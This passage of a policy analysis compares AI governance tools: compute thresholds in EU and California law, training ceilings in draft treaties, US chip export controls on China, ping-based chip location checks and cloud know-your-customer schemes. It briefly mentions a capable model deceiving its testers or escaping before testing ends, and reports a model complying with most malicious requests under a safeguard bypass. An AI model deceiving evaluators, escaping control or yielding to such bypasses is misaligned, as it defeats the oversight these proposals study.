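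The company justified the change by arguing that the least careful developers set the pace if the others stop. That is also an argument for putting the conditions into law, where they would bind every developer. State law does not yet do this. SB-53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment, and it did not prevent the change.

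The outside evaluators Amodei proposed in September 2026 would be a partial remedy. At Anthropic they would have desks, badges and nearly the same access as the company's own risk staff, and would be free to publish what they found. They would make it easier to check whether a model had reached a capability threshold, but would not restore the promise to stop. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, observes that much of what Amodei described had been binding in the EU for a year and that he did not mention Europe.

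### Objections to compute thresholds

The most familiar problem is that algorithms improve. MIRI uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a developer could match the model in the worked example with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 14 months, and would have no duty to notify the Commission.

Lowering the threshold at the same rate would keep it covering models with the same abilities. But the largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year, so a threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models would have to rise. Starting from 10^25, two years at these rates would lower the first threshold to about 10^24 and raise the second to 1.6 × 10^26. The two would then differ by a factor of more than 100, so a regulator has to choose between them.

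European law leans towards the second. It covers abilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and the Commission does not take this to mean a fixed level. A model could therefore fall outside the definition because others had overtaken it, even if its own abilities had not changed. This suits a regulator looking for new dangers, but it suits conditional scaling less well, because help with a biological weapon is no less dangerous once it has become cheap. The Commission can change the compute threshold, but the Act gives no formula for doing so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly.

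Lowering the threshold also has drawbacks. It would bring start-ups and university groups under the rules, and enforcement becomes more expensive as more developers become able to break a rule, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. Heim and Koessler treat the pace of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall. If society learns to cope with a given AI ability, for example by using AI to repair software as well as to attack it, the threshold could stay where it is or even rise.

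A second objection concerns compute that developers use after the main training run. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving it out of the count because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run, and developers repeat it so often that constant re-measurement would be a burden. They also reported that improvements made at this stage could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and suggested that regulators allow for this by setting the threshold lower. Their 2024 figures are out of date because developers now put far more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed this stage using about as much compute as the main run, so counting only the main run would have missed about half the total.

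The EU and California both count later training by the original developer toward a model's total compute. In the EU, another company that modifies the model takes on the full duties only if it uses more than about a third of the original compute. For the model in the example, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, many times what a useful modification may need.

Neither approach captures the compute a model uses at run time. A model can often solve harder problems if it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. If the model in the example writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 8 × 10^16 FLOP, less than a four-hundred-millionth of its training compute. The extra reasoning may make the model much more capable, but its training total does not change. Regulators can learn how capable it is with that reasoning only by testing it under the conditions in which people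 will use it.

Developers might also spread a training run over many sites. The thresholds would still apply, because they cover the run's total compute wherever the work takes place, but the evidence would be weaker. A cloud provider that reports large runs sees only its own share, and software that identifies training from patterns of power and network use is less accurate when several providers are involved. Honest developers would still report the full figure, so the difficulty is mainly in catching dishonest ones.

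### How far the "first filter" reply goes

The usual reply to all three objections is that a threshold is only a first filter. This reply works well against the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models, because their developers just have to do some paperwork and testing, and in Europe they can ask for an exemption.

Using a compute threshold to trigger further tests is a weaker answer to the complaint that the threshold misses dangerous models, because models below it don't get tested. Small models trained on biological data are the clearest example. The 2023 executive order gave them a threshold a thousand times lower than the general one, but Heim and Koessler doubted whether that would work. Data quality matters more than compute for these models, and they need so little compute that the rule would cover a great many laboratories.

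The reply is strongest for general-purpose models. Companies with the most compute usually also have very good algorithms, so a new danger is likely to appear first in a very large model, well above the compute threshold. Other models will later reach the same ability with less compute, but by then regulators should know what to look for. The threshold can therefore give early warning of a new ability, though it cannot confine that ability to developers with good safeguards.

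### The same number as trigger and as ceiling

A training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP triggers a set of duties in the EU but none under SB-53. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, one of those that Scholefield and colleagues review, would forbid the run everywhere because it exceeds an absolute limit of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would also forbid it, under a much lower cap. Bilge's limit is only two and a half times the EU's threshold, but it is a ceiling that no run may exceed, whereas crossing the EU's threshold only triggers duties.

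The difference between a trigger and a ceiling affects where regulators should set the threshold. If a trigger is too low, developers of harmless models waste some time and money, but if a ceiling is too low, they can't build those models at all. A ceiling that is too high may permit the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, and no one examines models that reach it. Supporters of a ceiling therefore want a wide margin of safety, while a trigger can sit close to the most advanced models. The two may also move in opposite directions, since regulators can raise a trigger when they learn that models of a certain size are harmless, whereas they have to lower a ceiling as algorithms improve.

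This reflects a disagreement about when the danger begins. Supporters of conditional scaling propose to train the model under tight security, find out what it can do and then decide how to proceed. That is reasonable if a dangerous model stays under control long enough for people to test it. Those who want a ceiling fear that a sufficiently capable model might deceive its testers or escape, in which case the test would come too late. Testing during development, as the conditional treaty requires, reduces this risk but does not remove it.

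In practice, a trigger can become a cap on training compute. If the institutes under the conditional treaty demanded proof of safety that no developer could supply, every run above the threshold would have to stop. Supporters of a pause could accept the treaty because of that possibility, and supporters of conditional scaling could accept it because they expect developers to supply the proof.

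## Why a national lead is thought to require denial

An export control depends on who is buying, unlike a compute threshold, which applies equally to every developer. An American company may buy as many of Nvidia's best chips as it can afford. A company with a Chinese parent needs a licence, which the United States government normally refuses for the best chips.

Proponents of this unequal treatment argue that the United States and its allies should keep advanced chips away from China because whoever has the most compute will build the strongest AI, China cannot soon make enough good chips of its own, and an American lead would bring safety, security or bargaining power. Amodei accepts each of these claims in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, but several writers usually placed in the same camp doubt at least one of them.

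### Whether compute decides who leads

Amodei was answering the objection that withholding chips would achieve little if clever engineering could replace them. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American models and seemed to have cost far less.

He replied that better methods make chips more valuable. In his illustration, a model that costs $10 million to train solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, and one that costs $100 million solves 60%. An improvement that doubles efficiency halves both costs. Developers still spend the $100 million and get a better model instead of keeping the savings, so a rival with the same improvement but fewer chips stays behind.

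He also argued that DeepSeek's costs were unremarkable. He guessed that the cost of a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, and judged DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, to be about a factor of two behind the leading American models. A model a year newer and that much weaker should cost about eight times less (4 × 2), roughly what DeepSeek had achieved. The company also reportedly owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, worth about $1 billion. Amodei guessed that the main American companies had only two or three times as many.

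Anthropic adds that algorithmic progress depends on compute, because researchers need chips to run experiments and increasingly use AI models to do the research. On this view, a lead in chips also produces a lead in algorithms.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives chips a smaller role in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He attributes about as much of AI's progress to better algorithms as to more compute, so he worries at least as much about theft from American laboratories as about access to chips. Anthropic is also concerned about copying. It accuses Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic treats this as a loophole to close, and says that distillation also needs a minimum amount of compute. But if distillation can keep a company with few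 chips close to the front, compute alone does not determine who leads.

### Whether China can replace the chips

Amodei's essay quotes an article he wrote with Matt Pottinger, a former White House official. The article called Huawei's Ascend chips "substantially less capable" than Nvidia's best. Amodei and Pottinger doubted that China could make enough Ascend chips even for its own companies, because they knew of no significant cluster of them outside China.

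Withholding chips also gives Huawei a home market without its strongest competitor. Supporters of denial therefore want to restrict chipmaking tools as well. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, Chinese factories rely on older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling and servicing these.

Aschenbrenner was much less confident. He thought in 2024 that Huawei's chips might be only two or three times worse than Nvidia's for the money, and that China had a reasonable chance of mass-producing them within a few years. China could also build power stations faster than the United States. Anthropic agrees that cheap, abundant energy is an advantage for China, but considers chips the tighter constraint.

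### A lead for safety and a lead for power

Some supporters want a lead mainly to leave time for caution. Anthropic expects a close race to tempt companies to cut corners and make governments reluctant to regulate. Amodei argued in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk that when two countries are level, nothing stops either from rushing ahead. Aschenbrenner thought the difference between a lead of one or two years and one of a month or two would matter greatly, and wanted the United States to be willing to use some of its lead to make its systems safe.

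Anthropic also argues that it matters who leads because Chinese developers take fewer precautions. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In American government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

A lead can also be a source of power. In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that if China obtained millions of chips, both it and the United States would have powerful AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. If it did not, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into "a durable advantage". In a footnote he says the aim is to prevent military dominance, and that people in China should still enjoy AI's benefits in science and medicine.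 His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. His *The Adolescence of Technology* goes beyond defence. According to The Decoder, it advocates using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

Denying chips to rivals is also thought to give the leading countries bargaining power. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips freely with one another and deny them to adversaries, so that other countries have a reason to meet the coalition's standards and join. Anthropic expects talks with China about AI safety to go best when the United States is far ahead.

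Once a country has a lead, using it for safety conflicts with keeping it for power. A laboratory that is 18 months ahead and spends six of them on safety tests has 12 left, which is a loss to anyone who wants the lead for power. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, "the lead is growing", which suggests that developers have not used most of it for safety. A lead over China also does not reduce competition among American companies, which may be only weeks apart. Unless they agree to slow down together or the government makes them, the extra time may never go to safety.

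In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang oppose pursuing a decisive lead. They expect any state that tries to monopolise superintelligence to provoke sabotage by its rivals, and propose that the great powers deter one another from trying. They still want governments to track advanced chips as carefully as the material for nuclear weapons, mainly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. Amodei also favours controls on chips, but with different targets.

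### How the rules define a controlled chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs the controls. Its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. With 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast, so its TPP is the same. Multiplying by the length of the numbers stops a manufacturer from lowering a chip's TPP by quoting its speed in a slower format.

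A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if its TPP is at least 4,800. BIS also measures performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without that second measure, a buyer could get around the limit by linking many small, efficient chips, each below 4,800.

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just inside the rules:

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Treatment of sales to China |
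|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,840 | Free of the 2022 rule because of its slower connections; licence needed since October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Designed to fall below the 2023 limits; government halted sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later |
| H200 | 15,840 | Licence normally refused until January 2026, then decided case by case |
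| B200 | 36,000 | Licence normally refused |

A licence requirement does not always block a sale. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant shows an unusual reason to approve it, while under case-by-case review it weighs each sale. The January 2026 policy moved chips to case-by-case review if their TPP was below 21,000 and their memory could transfer less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, but the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, does not.

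BIS also sorts destination countries into groups and applies the strictest treatment to those under an American arms embargo, including China. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that a sale to any company with a Chinese ultimate parent needs a licence, wherever that company is, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). An 18-month gap in enforcement may have let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips freely, although officials disputed that the gap had existed.

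### From the first controls to the H200

The October 2022 controls applied to chips that had both high TPP and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. A year later, BIS dropped the connection test, added a performance density test and extended the licence requirement to more countries.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely. Most other countries faced a national limit of roughly 50,000 H100s over two years, with exceptions for approved companies, and countries under an arms embargo could expect refusal. The rule would also have controlled the weights of some of the most advanced models. American companies and several allied governments objected,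 and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026.

Policy towards China changed more than once in the meantime. The administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). After a summit with Xi Jinping that year, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a chip with the H100's processing speed and more memory. BIS changed its licensing policy in January 2026. Because the chips come from Taiwan, the government could take a share by sending them through the United States and charging a 25% import tariff (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*,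 2026).

Chips approved for export to China were slow to ship. Companies applied to send 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records mark these chips "Approved, not shipped". In July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that exports of the H200 had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping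 powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In August, Beijing began admitting small numbers of H200s under its own import licences. Most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). In early November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

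Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter ending 25 October, then said on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping. At about $30,000 a chip, the stock in Hong Kong would be worth some $18 billion, far more than the reported sales, so most of it may still have been unsold.

The latest change concerns chips that Chinese companies use without owning. Earlier controls covered selling chips but not renting time on them, so a Chinese developer could train a model in a Malaysian data centre on chips it could not legally import. Since 19 November 2026, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s, to companies from China or other embargoed countries. That many H200s, working with 8-bit numbers at half their top speed, would take about five months to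 reach 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold.

BIS adds up the chips in data centres that share work over a network, so a Chinese customer cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large run between two linked sites. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, but exempts most sales to American companies there.

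In early December, American companies could still apply to sell H200s to China, but Nvidia had stopped doing so and the Chinese government was refusing most of the chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Congress was close to barring sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

### Selling chips as a way to lead

Some people who want the United States to stay ahead think it will lose its lead through denial. Their best-known spokesman is Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026 and lobbied for the H200 decision. In April he said that "to concede that market" was "a disservice to our country" (quoted in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, Technopolis News, 2026). According to Brussels Report, he expects Chinese researchers to turn to Huawei and other domestic suppliers if they cannot buy from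 Nvidia.

The argument for selling chips to China depends on software. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's chips using Nvidia's own tools, and switching to another chip means rewriting and retesting those programs. As long as Chinese developers use American chips, Huawei has fewer customers, less revenue and fewer people improving its software. The United States could also threaten to cut off buyers who had come to rely on American chips, a threat it gives up if it refuses to sell to them from the start.

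The Trump administration adopted a version of this view for the rest of the world. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the administration's aim as exporting an "American AI technology stack" of chips, data storage and models. Even when announcing the November 2026 restrictions, BIS (2026) said the United States was committed to promoting "the global adoption of American technology".

Anthropic also wants other countries to buy American AI, so the two sides disagree mainly about China. They also disagree about how closely to monitor buyers elsewhere, which was part of the dispute over the diffusion rule. Amodei rejects the underlying comparison with trade in telecommunications equipment. He argues that if AI is about to become the main source of military power, market share is a poor reason to sell it to an adversary.

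Anthropic's more specific answer is that if Chinese companies can use American chips at home, Huawei can export its own chips and China can offer cheap data centres to poorer countries. Selling American chips in China could then help Huawei compete with American companies elsewhere.

A bigger problem for Huang's argument is that Beijing turned away hundreds of thousands of chips in 2026 to avoid dependence, so selling it chips is unlikely to make it dependent. His supporters can reply that Beijing learned from years of controls not to rely on American suppliers, and that steady sales before 2022 might have worked. That is plausible, though China's large subsidies for chipmaking began well before the controls.

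The H200 policy was meant as a compromise. It offered China a chip attractive enough to compete with Huawei's but with less than half the processing performance of a B200. It satisfied few supporters of denial, since an H200 is almost seven times as powerful as the H20 that China could buy before. The dispute also divides the president's party. PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026) reports that on 3 December the Republican senator Jim Banks accused Huang of dismissing warnings about national security.

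### Evidence on the effect of the controls

The controls have probably kept China short of compute. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million leading AI chips to China, about 6% of the world's total. Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened the controls. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories name the shortage as a main constraint, and an executive at a cloud company called the effect of receiving American chips "huge, really huge". These executives have an interest in getting more chips, but they are also contradicting their own government, which insists that the controls are futile.

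If Epoch's count is comparable with the licence figures, the 879,000 chips approved would have increased China's stock by more than three-quarters, and the 3.4 million requested would have quadrupled it. Amodei's test in 2025 was whether China could get "millions of chips", and legal sales alone could have met it.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. Their 2025 report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, treats access to large amounts of compute as central to the American lead and argues for much stronger enforcement.

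Amodei thought that a billion dollars' worth of trade could be hidden but that ten billion would be difficult to hide. Federal prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. This single alleged scheme exceeded his lower figure but was discovered, which gives his view some support. Investigators are also looking into suspected diversion through Singapore in the Megaspeed case (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

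Renting chips abroad may have mattered as much as smuggling them. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. This was legal until November 2026, and a count of the chips inside China would not include those chips.

The controls' effect on AI models is much less clear than their effect on chip supplies. Amodei judged in January 2025 that DeepSeek's model was close to American models 7 to 10 months older. In May 2026, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". After 16 more months of controls, the lead had not visibly widened or reached the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for.

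Anthropic blames smuggling, offshore renting and distillation. A sceptic could say these figures show that chips matter less than Anthropic believes. The November rule offers a partial test. If it cuts off most offshore training and Chinese models then fall further behind, Anthropic's explanation gains support. If they keep pace, either distillation is the main reason or compute matters less than the argument requires.

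Sources also disagree about whether the controls have sped up China's own chipmaking. Phenomenal World considers them at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. James reports that domestic chips had taken over the Chinese market by August 2026. However, domestic chips could have a large share of a small market even during a severe shortage, and Huawei's tiny output compared with Nvidia's suggests that China had one. Because Beijing has also limited imports, neither the shortage nor the growth of domestic suppliers can be attributed to Washington alone.

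How much this matters depends on when powerful AI arrives. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely appear in 2026 or 2027. On that timetable, denial has to work for only a few years, and it hardly matters if China has a strong chip industry by 2035. If powerful AI is 15 years away, the United States may have given up its largest foreign market for chips and sped up the rise of its main competitor to gain a lead that ended before it was needed.

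## Tracking chips and checking cloud customers

An export licence names a chip's buyer and destination, but it cannot keep the chip there. American designers usually sell through server makers, distributors and resellers, and each sale gives smugglers a chance to divert chips, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview from Tavenner and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The interview cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the total by the end of 2025 was between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents. Epoch's median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI compute.

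Checking where chips are can help against smuggling, but it does little to stop a Chinese company from renting chips legally installed in Malaysia, because those chips are where they should be. Stopping that requires checking who is renting the chips.

### How a reply limits a chip's distance

Satellite positioning works badly for tracking chips because the signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre and are not secure enough against forgery, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Most proposals instead rely on timing a message to the chip and back, a method known as ping-based or delay-based location verification.

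The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, introduced the idea for AI chips in 2024, in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. A later technical outline with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes a system that would work roughly as follows:

1. An operator sets up trusted "landmark" servers in known places, mostly by renting space from cloud companies.
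2. The landmarks send messages to one another to learn how delay relates to distance on the local networks.
3. The chip's owner adjusts the firewall so that messages from the landmarks can reach the chip.
4. A landmark sends the chip a signed challenge, such as a new random number. The chip signs its answer with a secret key that the manufacturer installed, which proves which chip is answering.
5. The landmark times the reply. It repeats the measurement about 20 times and keeps the shortest time, because congestion can only slow a message down.
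6. Several landmarks do the same, and each result gives a circle on the map. The chip should be where the circles overlap.
7. The operator repeats the whole check over hours or days and flags a chip only if the readings are consistently suspicious.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to travel both ways, so the greatest possible distance is:

distance in km ≤ 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

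A 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,000 km. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, the chip could be no more than 1,500 km away.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore. The fastest possible reply takes 3 milliseconds. Cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay, so the real reply might take 8, which puts the chip within 800 km of the landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would need at least 26 milliseconds. An 8-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen, although the chip could still be somewhere in the region other than Kuala Lumpur.

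The method is hard to cheat because an owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. Routing the message through another country lengthens the delay and widens the circle in which the chip could be. A slow reply fails to confirm that the chip is where it should be, but it doesn't show where the chip is, so the operator can then investigate.

The limit set by the speed of light is certain but often too loose to be useful. The measurements in step 2 give a tighter limit. If nearly all 10-millisecond replies in a region came from within 600 km, the operator could use 600 km instead of 1,000. About 5% of past measurements would fall outside the proposed curve, so the operator needs repeated readings before accusing anyone.

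Researchers have located machines to within about 100 km in Europe, using 80 landmarks, and in the United States, using 450. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports a coarser resolution of a few hundred miles for early chip prototypes. Either can distinguish Malaysia from China, but it is harder to tell which side of a nearby border a chip is on. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, which adds only 1.3 milliseconds to a round trip, and ordinary network delays can easily exceed that. Landmarks would have to be much denser there. In countries with less developed networks, providers sometimes send domestic traffic abroad and back, which makes nearby chips look distant.

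### CSET's comparison of methods

In September 2026, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared these pings with the alternatives. It considered five kinds of method: physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation included satellite positioning, pings and "topology" methods, which infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

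To qualify, a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. Video, for example, is cheaper than a physical inspection, but Avellar (2026) warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that an owner could stage the scene or use AI to fake the feed.

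CSET compared pings with physical inspections by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Pings also scale better, because one server can check thousands of chips without anyone travelling to them. CSET describes the cost of a location system as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS was more optimistic in 2024, when it estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

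Physical inspections are still necessary because a smuggled chip will probably stop responding to location checks rather than respond from Shenzhen. Chips that have broken, changed owners or gone into storage also stop responding, and only a visit can establish why a particular chip has stopped.

An inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a company has moved 5% of the chips at a site, an inspector who asks to see 60 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). If it has moved only 1%, the inspector needs to see about 300 for the same chance. The expense comes mainly from travelling to many sites, so it makes sense to use pings to decide which ones to visit.

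CSET would let companies choose their own method at first, provided it met the four criteria. After a trial period, BIS could require whichever method had worked best or continue to let companies choose. One organisation would be responsible for knowing where each chip was supposed to be, even after several resales. This could be BIS, the chip designer or an outside body. Otherwise a reseller could lose track of a chip and every earlier seller could disclaim responsibility.

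CSET also wants a third party certified by BIS to run the landmarks and the servers that collect reports. A chip designer would have a conflict of interest because it could lose customers over evidence of smuggling. BIS has limited capacity. Avellar describes its budget as small and its technology as outdated, although the Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027. The United States had no system for accrediting outside export auditors when she wrote in July.

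### The limits of location checks

CSET supports location verification with reservations. Its team concluded that the technique would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that its "significant shortcomings" limit its net value and have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the extra expense might deter some smuggling, but that nobody can know exactly how much.

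Pings work only when a chip is switched on and connected, so they reveal little while it is in transit or in a warehouse, which is when resellers can divert it. Pings also depend on the chip's key staying secret. Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key. They propose recognising each chip by small differences in its hardware, and their prototype identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

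Older chips are another gap. Nvidia has developed software that can show which country a chip is in, but according to Tang and Tran it appears to work only on Blackwell-class chips, so the H100s and H200s already abroad would need another way to verify their location.

False alarms could also overwhelm a small agency. If a system covered a million exported chips and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, officials would have 1,000 false leads. They would probably have far fewer sites to visit, since a network fault tends to affect a whole data centre at once. But such a fault could make thousands of legitimate chips appear to vanish together, just as they would in a large smuggling operation.

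The most basic limitation of tracking is that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The article concludes that tracking would be unworkable at scale and would need international cooperation that does not exist. That overstates the case, because officials can use a rough location to choose which sites to inspect without understanding everything that happens there. But the article is right that a perfect map of chips would not have revealed most offshore training by Chinese companies.

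How much these limitations matter depends on the purpose. Supporters of a national lead need records of exported chips, showing the licensed destination and any sign that a chip has left it. The proposed Chip Security Act would require a security mechanism on advanced chips before export and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Supporters of a national lead don't need to track chips that stay in the United States. They can also tolerate missing some smuggled chips, because each one caught still makes the rival's shortage slightly worse.

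A pause needs a record of every chip, including those in American data centres. Seven of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations. A few missing chips matter little to an exporter, but enough of them in one place could violate a treaty. The register must also satisfy a rival government, and a contractor certified by BIS would not reassure Beijing about data centres in Virginia. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking AI agreements between rival states, objected that such an agreement needs at least "mutually trusted chip tracking". Without it, a government and its companies could secretly build data centres. The draft's author agreed that the problem was very important but thought the solutions were more political than technical.

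The location of chips matters least to supporters of conditional scaling, who want to know which developers are approaching a compute threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP, wherever they train. Regulators now have no independent check on the training totals that companies report. A register of who owns how many chips would help, but regulators would learn more from cloud providers.

### What a cloud provider can see

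A provider has to measure how many chips a customer uses, and for how long, in order to send a bill. That is enough for a rough calculation. If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days and uses them at 40% of their 16-bit speed, the total is:

10,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 86,400 × 30 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The provider therefore knows that this customer could have trained a model at the European threshold, but not whether the customer did. To find out, the provider would have to ask the customer or study more revealing signals, such as how the chips communicate.

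A provider can also use what it knows to reduce or cut off a customer's access at once, whereas a government cannot recall a chip it has allowed a company to export. This is a central argument of Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's 2023 proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The scheme borrows from know-your-customer rules that require banks to establish who their clients are. The government would set a compute threshold and adjust it as AI advanced. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones, but the scheme would leave ordinary users alone.

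Checking a customer's identity is hard because the customer can rent through a newly created company in a third country. Avellar recommends searching company filings and other public records for hidden links to restricted firms. She also suggests comparing a customer's stated purpose with its known line of business. A request for 5,000 chips from a small furniture importer, for example, should prompt further questions. But a check made at signing does not show how the customer later uses the chips, so the provider would also have to monitor use.

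### Splitting work to stay below a threshold

Customers can avoid notice by dividing their work among several providers or accounts. If a developer splits a run of 10^26 FLOP equally among ten accounts, each uses only 10^25, and a provider watching for 10^26 won't notice. Members of a working group convened by Tang and Tran's institute said that a threshold might therefore need to be a tenth the size of the runs the government wants to catch.

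A lower threshold subjects more legitimate customers to checks. To tell coordinated accounts from unrelated ones, providers might have to compare payment details, access times and patterns of use. State-backed customers might evade these checks while universities and start-ups had to comply with them. Tang and Tran therefore want limits on what providers collect, how long they keep it and who can see it. Other members of the group thought the rules could stay narrow, because ordinary research uses orders of magnitude less compute than training a leading model.

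A shared ledger would solve part of this problem. If every provider reported its large customers' totals to one office, that office could add them up without seeing anyone's code or data. A developer that openly used ten providers would then appear as one customer with 10^26 FLOP. The office would still miss the combined total of a developer hiding behind ten shell companies, unless identity checks linked those companies.

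Conditional scaling needs this ledger more than the other strategies do. The ledger would have to cover customers of every nationality, since an American company can build a dangerous model as easily as a foreign one, but it could omit those far below the threshold. Supporters of a national lead would want providers to identify foreign customers and their ultimate owners, even when the customers rent much less, but would have little reason to examine American customers.

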